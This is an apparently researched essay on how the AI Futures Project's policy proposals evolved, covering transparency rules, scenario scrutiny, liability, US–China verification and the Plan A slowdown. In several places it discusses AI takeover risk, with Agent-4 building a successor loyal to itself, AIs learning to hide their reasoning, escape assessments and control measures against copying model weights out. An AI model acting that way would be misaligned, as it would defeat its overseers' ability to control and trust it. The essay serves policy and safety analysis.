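| US–China coordination | The two countries ease the competition between them so that nobody develops models without strong safety cases, and enforce this with inspectors and verification built into chips | Slowing only "if necessary for safety" |

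This approach relies mostly on the safety case. A company could argue that its AGIs were not secretly working against people, or that even if they were, they could not put humanity on a catastrophic path. The second claim is harder to establish than it sounds. In AI 2027, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and the group counted that as a catastrophic path even though no visible disaster follows for some time.

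If the safety cases were too weak, companies would refrain from developing or deploying better AIs. The group did not say who would decide that a case was too weak or what would happen to a company that went ahead anyway. It also did not say how long a slowdown should last or give a year by which superintelligence should or should not exist.

Most of the conditions depend on what AIs can do. Governments would go on high alert as companies automate AI research, whether that happens in 2027 or 2035, so a change in the forecast would not change the measure. But governments have to commit money to preparedness before they know when they will need it, and some of that money would be wasted if AGI turned out to be decades away.

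### Measures that help in many futures

The group wanted recommendations that would be good despite this uncertainty. TubeGraph's *Overview of AI Futures’ AI2027 Report and Its Policy Implications*, a machine-made summary of an interview that Kokotajlo and Larsen gave to the venture capital firm Redpoint, uses the phrase "robustly good" and connects the idea to uncertainty about timelines. The summary misspells both men's names, so it is weak evidence for their exact words, but the idea fits what the group wrote elsewhere.

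According to the summary, the near-term measures were:

- more openness about what models can do, with no large gap between the models companies use internally and those they release
- much more investment in alignment research
- better security, so that advanced models do not spread immediately
- published safety cases and model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave

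Kokotajlo and Larsen said governments might need a more drastic measure if an intelligence explosion was under way and they had not yet taken radical steps. They described a treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence until researchers had solved alignment, and acknowledged that it was far outside the political mainstream.

This sorting makes sense because publishing a safety case has little downside if AGI is twenty years away and could matter a great deal if it is two years away. A treaty halting superintelligence would have major downsides if it turned out to be unnecessary.

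An interviewee in a video that 80,000 Hours made in the summer of 2025 takes the same two-stage position. He argues that companies should not be allowed to build superintelligence until they can make it safe and democratically accountable. Because a law in one state or country would not bind its rivals, he calls this the challenge to prepare for when "powerful AI is imminent". Until then, he usually advocates transparency, which builds awareness and the capacity to act. The transcript does not name him, but his remarks closely match Kokotajlo's views.

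Kokotajlo, speaking for himself, gave a fuller example of early preparation in Rodriguez's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (2025), an 80,000 Hours interview released on 21 October. His group had run many tabletop exercises in which people played governments and companies. He said that in probably a majority of them the American and Chinese players badly wanted a deal but didn't trust each other not to keep a secret data centre. He thought it would be relatively easy to find most of the world's AI chips and check whether they were switched on. He thought more research was needed to tell whether a chip was training a new model or only running an existing one, and even more to do so without exposing state secrets.

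He said that enforcing a deal with the technology available then might mean the two governments shutting down each other's data centres and sending inspectors to check that the chips were cold. Research could cut the cost of enforcement by orders of magnitude. It would be useful whenever the governments wanted a deal, without committing either of them to sign one.

One way to check whether a policy is robust is to ask people who expect a very different future. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen did something close to this in November 2025, when they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists known for expecting AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. The policies listed in an AI-generated abstract of the essay include developer transparency, independent audits, government capacity to track AI, keeping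 AI from running critical systems autonomously, and preventing AIs from improving themselves without monitoring.

Agreement between people with such different forecasts is better evidence that a policy is robust than one group's confidence in its own list. But two camps can both support "transparency" and still disagree about how much companies should have to disclose, and a machine-written abstract has too little detail to show whether they do.

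### Writing out the future in which a plan works

Kokotajlo's other answer to uncertainty, drawn from his forecasting, was to write concrete scenarios. He said on the Lawfare podcast that this helps people "stress test" their ideas, because a vague picture of the future often turns out to be inconsistent. He and Lifland had run sessions in which people wrote down how they expected AI to develop. Several listed the advances they expected soon, skipped ahead fifteen years to superintelligence, then realised that the remaining steps should not take that long and moved their timelines earlier.

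In October 2025 the group applied this to policy, in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo wrote it, according to the byline on reallyducksoup's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), a blog's repost dated 29 October. They proposed that anyone recommending a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The procedure works roughly like this:

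1. Describe a specific future in which a government adopts the policy.
2. At each stage, ask what happens next.
3. Check whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every government and company has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.
4. Change an assumption and see whether the policy still works. For example, suppose a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or AGI takes longer and China has time to build its own chip industry.
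5. Revise the policy, or the story, wherever it breaks.

Turner and Kokotajlo thought this would expose several common weaknesses. A call for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI might turn out to have no details. A promise to retrain displaced workers might rest on a bad analogy with earlier automation, since AGI could also learn the jobs those workers moved into. Someone who wants America to win the race against China would have to explain what America would do after winning. Someone who proposes a treaty would have to remember that its signatories would probably be looking for ways to break it.

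They had caught a mistake of their own this way. In a draft of their next scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. Then they realised that most of the technology needed to verify a robust agreement did not exist. They added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. They also changed the policies they wanted governments to prioritise at the time, which helps explain why Kokotajlo was calling for more money for verification research that same month.

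Turner and Kokotajlo explained what passing the test would prove by comparing a scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. They said a client should not hire a firm just because it has a blueprint, but can reasonably turn away a firm without one.

### Where liability falls short

Their most developed example was liability, the legal rule that makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. The aim is to give AI companies a financial reason to take precautions.

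Turner and Kokotajlo asked what liability would change at the point in AI 2027 where OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with its Chinese rival two months behind. Continuing risks losing control of the AI, and shutting it down probably gives up the lead. They concluded that liability might have prevented some risky public releases earlier but would not resolve this decision.

Liability deters a company only if someone is left to collect damages. If Agent-4 takes over, there may be no courts and nobody to sue, so the threat is weakest in the outcome that worries the group most. Liability also doesn't reduce the pressure to keep racing, because it does nothing to keep OpenBrain's rival from overtaking it if OpenBrain stops. And because OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only inside the company, outsiders may not suffer the smaller harms that would lead to earlier lawsuits.

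Turner and Kokotajlo gave a defender of liability two possible replies, one of which was to reject the scenario. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI expects courts to survive the accidents, in which case liability can work as intended. Turner and Kokotajlo accepted this reply because the disagreement would then be about which future is more likely, and they thought that was useful to argue about. They objected to people who already expected a race and misaligned AI but still proposed liability.

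They also accepted that a defender could say liability was meant only to improve things a little as part of a larger package, not to solve the race. They said their test was most useful for grand plans. For a smaller measure, they suggested finding a scenario in which it makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the most likely story to reach it.

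A defender of liability could also object that the example moves quickly, because OpenBrain has a lead of only two months and needs an answer almost at once. If full automation of AI research took ten years instead, judges could decide many smaller cases along the way, insurers could demand better safeguards, and companies might be much more careful by the time they had an Agent-4. The case for liability therefore depends partly on how fast the scenario moves, and the authors' forecasts allowed for a wide range of speeds.

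### The risk of trusting one story

Turner and Kokotajlo wrote that perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario was anchoring on it too much, since even a best guess about the future may not be very likely. They also cited the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it. Their remedy was "policy robustness", meaning policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds, and they planned to write many scenarios with different starting points.

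That warning applies to forecasts as well as policies. Kokotajlo had described people moving their dates earlier after writing scenarios. Some may have noticed a real gap in their reasoning, but others may have changed their dates because a detailed story made rapid progress easier to imagine. If so, writing scenarios set mostly in one year would make that year seem too likely and the policies that suit it seem too good.

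A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog raised a different objection. He thought the test of whether the world is in equilibrium fails when leaders act on ego or whim, as he thought Donald Trump did on tariffs and export controls. The respondent, apparently one of the writers, allowed that a plan could depend on the president behaving irrationally, provided the planner argued that he probably would behave that way. This keeps the method usable, but such a plan is only as reliable as its author's prediction of one person's behaviour.

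### Marsh's two recommendations

In December 2025 the group published *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh that applied the same test to American policy. Marsh was a visiting fellow at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and had worked closely with the group for some months. He wrote that the post did not necessarily represent the group's views, though most of its staff tentatively agreed with it. He also told hostile readers to wait "a couple of months" for a fuller plan that would be easier to attack. That plan came out about seven months later.

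Marsh sorted possible futures into four plans, which the group already used internally:

| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree on a verified slowdown |
| B | The American government builds a lead of at least a year, then spends it on alignment research |
| C | A leading company that is somewhat worried about alignment tries to gain time for it |
| D | Companies race, and the leader is not worried |

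He thought Plan A was by far the safest and also the least likely. He wanted to find steps for the next two or three years that would make Plan A more likely and improve the other plans if it never happened.

Marsh's first recommendation was a joint select committee on AGI, a small committee drawn from both houses of Congress that would investigate the possibility of an intelligence explosion. It could run for two years, with its own staff and the power to summon company leaders and demand confidential documents. Marsh argued that very few members of Congress understood what the companies were trying to build, and that the existing committees were too large and overloaded to learn quickly. He also favored Congress because its members hold varied views and are not all replaced when a new president takes office, which makes it harder for one faction to control the technology.

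Marsh's second recommendation, which he called sensible chip policy, had two parts. A registry would record the owner and location of each powerful AI chip. The government would also develop equipment that limited a data centre to inference (running existing models), so that nobody could use it to train new ones. Marsh expected AI companies to fight any agreement that unplugged their chips, because those chips earned their revenue. Letting the companies keep serving customers would reduce that resistance.

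Marsh wanted this work to start soon because delay would make a deal harder to verify, as there would be many more chips to find and China would be making more of its own. He described keeping a deal possible as perhaps the "most robustly good" kind of intervention, because he saw few harmful side effects in any of the four plans. He used robustness in a different sense from the Redpoint summary, since he was comparing futures by how governments and companies behaved. He said much less about whether his advice would hold for different arrival dates.

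He was less sure about several measures that other people recommended, including security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing models. Such security would reduce theft, but it might also hide AI progress from the outside world and make a secret intelligence explosion more likely. Better security had been on the near-term list in the Redpoint interview. The two positions are compatible, since a company can improve its security without reaching that standard.

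### Why the median makes a poor trigger

Of the measures Marsh discussed, export controls on AI chips depended most on the arrival date. He thought they would probably be useful in Plan B "under short timelines", because China would have less computing power during the critical period. But they would also encourage smuggling and push China to build its own chip industry, which would make later controls less effective. With more time, those drawbacks could outweigh the benefits. Marsh left export controls out of his firm recommendations, which was the right choice for someone looking for measures that are robust to different dates.

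Leaving the median out of the other recommendations is also defensible, because a median is a poor guide to when preparation should start. If a verification system takes three years to build, and a government begins when its forecaster's median for AGI is three years away, the forecast implies a 50% chance that AGI will arrive before the system is ready.

A government that would accept only a 10% chance of being late has to use the early part of the forecast instead. In the invented forecast from earlier, which has a median in 2030, the cumulative probability passes 10% in the spring of 2027, so the government would have to start work in the spring of 2024, about six years before the median. Moving probability from 2029 and 2030 to the 2040s would not change that starting date.

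None of the 2025 texts contains such a calculation, and nobody gave a figure for how close AGI would have to be before transparency stopped being enough. According to the Redpoint summary, the superhuman coder might be the milestone that alerts the public, since extreme developments would then be only a few months away. That might be enough time to pass an emergency law, but not to invent the verification technology that Turner and Kokotajlo had found missing from their own story.

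## What happened to the call for transparency?

In October 2024, before he published AI 2027, Kokotajlo was pressing AI companies to reveal what their AIs could do, but would have let them keep their methods secret. By July 2026 his group wanted them to publish their methods too, under a treaty binding both American and Chinese companies. Four weeks later the group drafted rules for the United States to adopt alone, which required companies to publish only some of their safety research.

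### The four measures of October 2024

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, disagreed about the bill. They did agree that the public could not sensibly debate rules for AI while a few companies kept most of the leading research to themselves. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed four measures:

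- When a company first saw a major new capability in one of its AIs, judged by its own safety plan, it would tell the public. It could report through the federal AI Safety Institute, which could withhold the company's name.
- Companies would publish the documents that set out how they want their AIs to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model spec.
- Companies would publish their safety cases, with redactions where needed. No regulator would have to approve them, but scientists and the public could look for mistakes.
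- Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection along the lines of the final text of SB 1047.

Under Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, a company would announce that an AI had a new capability without revealing "proprietary details about how a capability was attained". They thought each of their proposed measures would help on its own, either as a law or as a voluntary commitment.

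Their argument did not rely on an early date for AGI. They wrote that they were deeply uncertain about where AI was heading, and that forecasts for the next decade ranged from AGI to something like the arrival of word processing. They chose transparency because it had fewer downsides than other regulation and more people were likely to support it.

### The danger of a secret project

On 18 April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo released the AI Futures Project post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which he had kept in draft for a year. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected this delay to grow once a company had AGI, because its leaders would fear public backlash and not want to alert their rivals.

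A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the most powerful AIs in the world were trustworthy. Kokotajlo thought they would most likely mistake misaligned AIs for safe ones. If they judged correctly, those few people would hold unprecedented power. He expected the White House to be in on the secret, which would make it harder for a whistleblower to stop the project.

Kokotajlo had once thought openness was bad for humanity because it would speed up a race that the least careful company might win. He gave several reasons for changing his mind. He now believed companies would race about as hard as they could whether or not their rivals announced anything. He had also underrated the danger of concentrated power, because he had assumed it was enough for "good guys" to reach AGI first. And he had thought of openness too simply, as a choice between releasing a model's weights and keeping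 everything secret.

His recommendations went well beyond the Time article, which he still endorsed:

| Who would act | What Kokotajlo asked for in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chief executives | A public promise not to train AGI in secret |
| Companies | A public leaderboard of their best internal results, once their AIs reached an agreed benchmark score |
| Companies | Monitored access for at least ten thousand outside researchers to every model still in use internally |
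| Companies | An up-to-date public safety case, which employees could criticise online without asking permission |
| Government | Regulation or executive orders to make these reports compulsory |

Kokotajlo accepted that transparency would tell some bad actors things sooner, but he thought people exaggerated the harm. He expected that the Chinese government would probably find out anyway through spying and hacking, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He added that a safety case would not help a rival go faster. His argument is reasonable for publishing test scores and safety cases but much weaker for publishing training methods, which would help a rival go faster. In 2025 he was not asking companies to publish their training methods.

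### Prompts, specs and Europe's rules

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the hidden text that a chatbot reads before each conversation, and then published the prompt. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* urged other companies to do the same and asked governments to consider requiring it. It described this as a good cause for countries outside the AI race, since a rule in any large market could push companies to publish their prompts everywhere.

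Progress was uneven. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), OpenAI was not disclosing the system prompts of its most advanced systems by mid-2025, and Meta was not disclosing the one used in its own service.

The group cared more about the model spec than the prompt. Anyone with access can change a prompt in minutes, which makes it a tempting target for clumsy abuse. But a company willing to take longer could train a bias into the AI itself, and the published prompt would not reveal it. The group worried about a chatbot that gently steered users towards its owner's opinions, or recommended an advertiser's drug to someone who was feeling sad. It also worried about superintelligence. In some of its tabletop exercises, the outcome had depended on whether the spec told the AIs to obey the chief executive even when his orders were unethical.

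A company could publish one spec and secretly train its AI on another. To guard against this, the group proposed protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, who could expose the lie and leave the company facing charges such as securities fraud. Companies could redact dangerous details, such as bomb-making techniques, if they explained why outsiders should trust the redactions. The group did not ask companies to release the rest of the training process, because it thought there would be too much for them to release and for anyone else to sort through. A little over a year later, Plan A asked for almost all of it.

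Later in 2025 the AI Futures Project reviewed the European Union's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, a company that releases a frontier model in Europe reports to the European AI Office on several matters:

- its test results, within three weeks of release
- its forecasts of when its models will reach the next level of risk
- its security measures, and any serious incidents
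- the model's spec and system prompt

The group called the Code a win for humanity but found gaps. Regulators would see much more than the public, and employees would get no new whistleblower protections. Companies would not have to report on models they used only internally, which was the danger Kokotajlo had described in April. The group expected companies near AGI to release fewer models and use more of their chips for their own research, so Brussels would receive few if any reports when they mattered most.

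The group asked companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports and to justify any redactions, though it thought they should still be able to protect intellectual property. It also wanted the United States and China to pass laws that copied the best parts of the Code and fixed its weaknesses. It warned that governments would eventually have to do much more than enforce transparency.

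In December Marsh suggested transparency between governments as a first step towards a larger deal. The United States and China would agree to show each other their progress in AI and let each other verify what was happening in their large data centres. He thought this would lay the groundwork for later agreements without limiting the United States strategically.

### Total research transparency

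Plan A extended the idea to nearly everything that AI researchers do outside the data centres that serve customers. Developers would publish the architectures (designs) of their models and their alignment techniques, as well as their training methods, according to the summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI risk, gives a simple version of the rule. Anyone could see roughly whatever an AI company's researchers can see and run whatever experiments they can run, including further training of existing models. But nobody, including the companies' own researchers, could copy model weights or look at them directly. The rule would also protect customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information. In 2025, Kokotajlo had wanted to keep weights out of terrorists' hands, and Plan A kept that limit.

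The group expected that more people would work on safety with full knowledge of the systems they were studying, and that outsiders would notice dangerous practices or hidden biases. Governments would be able to check more easily that companies were keeping to an agreement. Companies would have less reason to race, since their competitors would immediately have access to anything they discovered. Kokotajlo thought that publication, together with a ban on rapid intelligence explosions, would let other companies and countries catch up, so no single company could build an overwhelming lead.

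He also repeated the Time article's argument that people deserve to know what values companies are putting into powerful AIs. In 2024 he had thought a published spec would meet that need, but a spec contains only what a company says it wants, not the training records that show what it did.

A METR employee with practical reasons to like the rule wrote the Planned Obsolescence post. The employee had just spent months on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed how likely AIs inside the leading companies were to escape human control. METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people could not read, but not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

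Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. When the group was able to talk to other experts, considerations came up that it had missed. Under Plan A's rule, outsiders could have joined the discussion from the first day.

Public training code would also make enforcement easier. Suppose the two governments agree that companies should not put much pressure on an AI's written reasoning during training, because the AI might learn to hide what it is thinking. Today an auditor has to define "much pressure", ask the company about it and rely on the company to answer honestly. If the training code is public, researchers at rival companies can inspect it, and they have the expertise to spot a violation and a commercial reason to report it.

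This account comes from one supporter of the group's aims, but it describes obstacles the writer had met. The writer also doubted that the rule would be adopted, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable secrets, and the United States would have to lose much of its lead over China. The writer predicts that the world will probably settle for outside auditors, which would leave less certainty about whether the AIs can be trusted.

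### The dispute over leaked algorithms

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the rule could undo the rest of Plan A. The treaty depends on controlling giant data centres. If researchers can publish freely, one of them may find an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI can run on modest hardware, and then controlling the data centres will no longer be enough. The commenter pointed out that Google had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had built their businesses on it.

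The commenter wanted nearly the opposite policy. Researchers would need security clearances, and spreading advanced AI knowledge would be a serious crime. The United States and China would have officials working in each other's laboratories so that the secrecy would not alarm either government.

Defenders of Plan A replied that the plan does try to hold back better algorithms, by steering companies to get most of their improvements from larger training runs. Another participant believed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depended on having a lot of computing power, so a small laboratory was unlikely to leap ahead. But someone else pointed out that if governments hold back algorithms while the number of chips keeps growing, a sudden breakthrough will do more damage, because there will be far more hardware to run it on.

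Kokotajlo, who appears to have written the main replies, thought secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, and he objected to restricting speech in general. He was open to the tougher policy if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm. He also wrote that Plan S, a much longer halt that AI 2040 includes as an alternative, might even be better than Plan A.

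Another participant pointed out a weakness in the commenter's proposal. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of a dangerously efficient algorithm, and each could then run it in a hidden project. The commenter conceded that this would still be very bad, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. The purpose of secrecy was to delay the discovery.

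Part of the disagreement is about whether publication would speed up research or slow it down. Suppose three companies each discover ten different improvements a year. Each advances by ten improvements if they keep their discoveries secret and by thirty if they publish. Publication would slow the leading companies only if it caused them to cut their research by more than two-thirds. If all three found the same ten improvements, publication would give them nothing new, and even a small cut in research would slow them down. The group's argument about incentives may be right, but the effect would have to be large to outweigh the sharing of different discoveries.

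Under Plan A, the governments could ban research that worried them, so the plan does not depend on incentives alone. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, the ability of an AI to learn on the job from relatively little data. Because research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice and begin a frantic debate about what to do. A secret project might have continued unnoticed, but by the time the debate starts, everyone knows about the idea. One critic who quoted the passage complained that AI 2040 has no procedure for settling such disputes, short of the destruction of data centres threatened if the treaty collapses.

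Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepted much of the underlying worry. He agreed that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, no treaty can be verified. He thought there were easy ways to slow this down, but that stopping it entirely might take authoritarian-seeming measures. He proposed finishing the work that needs the treaty within a few decades. That defence is sound only if efficient algorithms arrive slowly, and publication could speed up their arrival by an amount that neither side estimated.

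### A narrower rule for America alone

In late July 2026 Kokotajlo said he now thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Days later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* dropped total research transparency from the domestic plan.

The group thought the rule would still make verification easier and discourage companies from advancing their AIs. But if the United States acted alone, American companies would give their algorithms to Chinese rivals and get nothing back. The group believed that much of China's progress already came from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models. Its domestic plan depended on keeping the American lead, which gives the United States time to slow down. Under a treaty, Chinese companies would have to publish too, and both countries would limit what anyone could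 do with the results.

The group admitted that the answer depended on whether Chinese companies would steal the algorithms anyway. The same post describes American companies as far from secure against hackers working for a government. If Chinese companies already steal most of the algorithms they want, publishing them gives away little more, and the case for the narrower rule weakens. The group did not try to estimate how much they steal.

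The August rule applies only to safety research. The government would require each leading company to use a minimum share of its computing power for such research and publish the work, or donate that computing power to outside safety nonprofits. The group credited the idea to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

Requiring companies to publish their results discourages them from labeling ordinary development as safety research. A regulator would otherwise struggle to detect this, because much AI research makes systems both safer and more capable, and companies know far more about their own work than any official does. A company that must publish gains little from mislabeling, because it pays the full cost of the experiment and its competitors benefit too.

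The group suggested introducing the rule in stages:

1. The government sets the minimum low enough that it would do little harm if companies spent all of it on making their AIs more capable.
2. Companies publish the results of everything they run on this computing power. They also publish the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Researchers who want to withhold more can appeal to independent auditors, who decide case by case. The auditors see the full records and make sure that companies publish any advance in capabilities.
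4. The government adjusts the rules until the research is improving safety without adding much to capabilities, and then raises the minimum.

The exceptions exist because total openness could make the research less useful. A company that had to publish everything might run its safety experiments on old or simplified models to protect its best code, and the findings might not apply to its most advanced models.

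The second and third steps could conflict. If a team finds a better architecture while doing safety research, the exception allows the company to hide the code, but the auditors have instructions to get the advance published. The group expected to work out such details in trials and said it was unsure of the best design.

It also described an alternative that it considered competitive with its own proposal. Companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much the discoveries would help the companies' main models. This would leak less to rivals, but it would require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

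### What survived

The table follows the main types of information through the different versions.

| Information | October 2024 | 2025 posts | Plan A, July 2026 | United States alone, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of internal AIs | Companies announce major new ones | Companies post their best internal results | Public, as part of the research | Auditors test internal models |
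| How the company wants its AI to behave | Companies publish the spec | Companies publish specs and prompts | Public, along with the training methods | No separate rule |
| Safety cases | Public, with no approval needed | Public, with free criticism by staff | Anyone can check them against the research | Outside assessors use them to estimate risk |
| Algorithms and training methods | Companies keep them secret | Companies keep them secret | Public | Public only if they come from the required safety research, with exceptions |
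| Model weights | Not discussed | Secret | Secret | Secret |

The group still believed that outsiders need to know what companies are building and supported protecting whistleblowers. It greatly expanded what companies would have to publish, then narrowed it again for a country acting without a treaty. The August plan relies more on auditors than on the public. It encourages companies to share how they divide their computing power, whether they trained their AIs to look safer than they are, and what safety incidents they have had, but lets them share this with outside assessors instead of publishing it.

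The group's biggest reversal was on trade secrets, which it had protected in 2024 and 2025 but then proposed to abolish for frontier research. The treaty is the most likely explanation, because an American company loses less by publishing if its Chinese rivals must publish too. The August retreat is consistent with this.

Neither Kokotajlo nor the group attributed any of these changes to a new AGI forecast. Kokotajlo said he first changed his mind because of the race and the danger of concentrated power, and the group attributed the August version to the lack of a treaty. The timing of the forecasts doesn't suggest a connection either, since Kokotajlo's median moved later and then earlier again while the group was working on Plan A. In August the group said its members disagreed about when to start slowing AI down partly because their forecasts differed, but it did not apply that reasoning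 to what companies should publish.

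## What happened to the idea of slowing down?

By August 2026 Kokotajlo's group agreed that the United States should slow AI down but disagreed about when to start. Sixteen months earlier, *AI 2027* had included a slowdown as part of a fictional scenario, in which a committee voted for it by six to four and it gained four months. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likened that ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw by a losing American football team.

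In mid-2025 the group made slowing down conditional on companies failing to produce strong safety cases, and held a treaty halting superintelligence in reserve. It did not say how long the slowdown or the halt should last. By October 2025, a draft of its next scenario had the United States and China pause before either had a superhuman coder, and so before the danger arose. Plan A, which followed, made delay the first of its four principles and referred to the end of the delay in its title.

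### Why the delay ends around 2040

Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) sets out the scenario's calendar. Hamamoto, a business consultant, wrote the guide with AI help and says he checked it against the scenario and its supplements.

- **2029:** the two governments make their deal. Companies stop all new training runs but keep running existing models.
- **2030:** research restarts under joint rules.
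- **2030 to 2035:** AIs improve to about the level of top human experts.
- **2035:** the governments hold capabilities at that level.
- **2040:** regulators start to loosen the rules, and the careful climb to superintelligence resumes.

The scenario's no-deal date of 2030 reflects the view of Larsen, who led the project. When work on Plan A began, he thought there was a roughly even chance that AI research would be fully automated by 2030. Kokotajlo expected faster progress.

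In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave his own reasons, not the group's, for limiting the length of the delay. His biggest worry about going too slowly is that the treaty collapses. The American–Russian START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. He also worries about chips that a government manages to hide. He estimates these at 1.5% of the total, while the scenario's figure is no more than about 1%. The group calculated that a country training a secret AI on them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Another reason to limit the delay is his worry about dangerous AIs that need only modest hardware. And the longer people wait for help from advanced AI, the longer they live with other dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Alexander concludes that the work needing the treaty should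 take a decade or two.

How long to wait depends heavily on how durable the treaty is. If it has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 57% chance of lasting the eleven years from 2029 to 2040 and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. At 2% a year, the chances are 80% and 55%. Nobody knows the true rate, and the two precedents Alexander chose differ greatly.

Kokotajlo's reasons for 2040 depend on when the treaty starts and how long it holds, not on when AGI would otherwise arrive, so a new AGI forecast leaves that date roughly unchanged. The forecast does affect whether a treaty in 2029 comes soon enough. The summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives his median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. This implies about an even chance that companies would set off the intelligence explosion before the treaty meant to prevent it was in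 place.

### How AI improves in the meantime

Plan A is a slowdown only by comparison with an intelligence explosion. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable AIs may be and raise it together. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models, in data centres that both governments monitor. Under the plan, companies get most of their gains from bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't take back a leaked algorithm.

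In the scenario's 2032 chapter, real GDP grows by about 50% in one year. Kokotajlo has said that GDP could double every year even during the slowdown. Alexander uses these figures to answer people who equate slowing AI with stagnation. He thinks a slowdown would still bring faster change than most enthusiasts for rapid progress expect.

The governments stop raising the ceiling at the level of top human experts because the group's safety proposals are meant for AIs at that level. Today's methods for giving AIs the right goals might still mostly work there. If they fail, the fallback is control, which means preventing an AI from doing much harm even if it wants to. As Alexander describes it, the data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and guards search everyone who enters or leaves for storage devices. AIs from rival companies and countries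 watch each other, companies keep their models' written reasoning readable, and testers constantly try to break the system. Alexander doesn't expect these measures to contain a superintelligence.

With AIs contained in this way, humans and billions of expert-level AIs would work on alignment. Alexander writes of spending about ten years on it, although the scenario's dates allow only five, from 2035 to 2040. Once people have good reason to trust the AIs, governments give them final control over things like nuclear weapons, while elected leaders keep running ordinary policy. Alexander writes that the AIs start an intelligence explosion soon after 2040 only for the sake of the story, and that if they said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long. By then, peace would no longer depend on a treaty between governments that distrust each other.

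### The plans compared

The lettered plans in Marsh's guest post came from Greenblatt, who set them out in 2025. AI 2040 kept the letters, added a Plan S for stopping altogether, and split Plan C to separate government regulation from a company's voluntary restraint. Lifland then estimated how well each plan would go if someone attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto reports the figures, and the last column gives the range across five of the six authors.

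| Plan | What happens | Time from Automated Coder to an AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified US–China slowdown with published research | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI programme and spends the lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
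| C+ | Domestic regulation buys time, without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources on safety | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland wrote that he was "very much not confident" in the exact figures but was confident that Plan A was substantially better than Plans B to D. By his estimates, going from Plan D to Plan C adds only about a month to takeoff but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 points, so most of that gain must come from what the leading company does with its resources. Going from Plan C+ to Plan A adds four and a half years to takeoff and 27 points to the chance of avoiding a takeover. Domestic regulation alone gets a little over 40% of the way from the worst plan to the best.

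Plans A and D differ much more in safety work than in time. Lifland estimated that Plan D would produce 200 researcher-years of safety work and Plan A would produce a million. He estimated the computing power for that work at 500,000 years of use of an H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, under Plan D and 100 billion years under Plan A.

The authors disagree widely about how dangerous a race would be. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D run from Kokotajlo's 10% to Greenblatt's 55%, but under Plan A they run only from 70% to 81%. This narrow range is a stronger argument for Plan A than any of the medians, because people who disagree about how hard alignment is can still nearly agree on how the plan would turn out. Even so, their estimates leave a 20–30% chance of losing control under the plan they like best.

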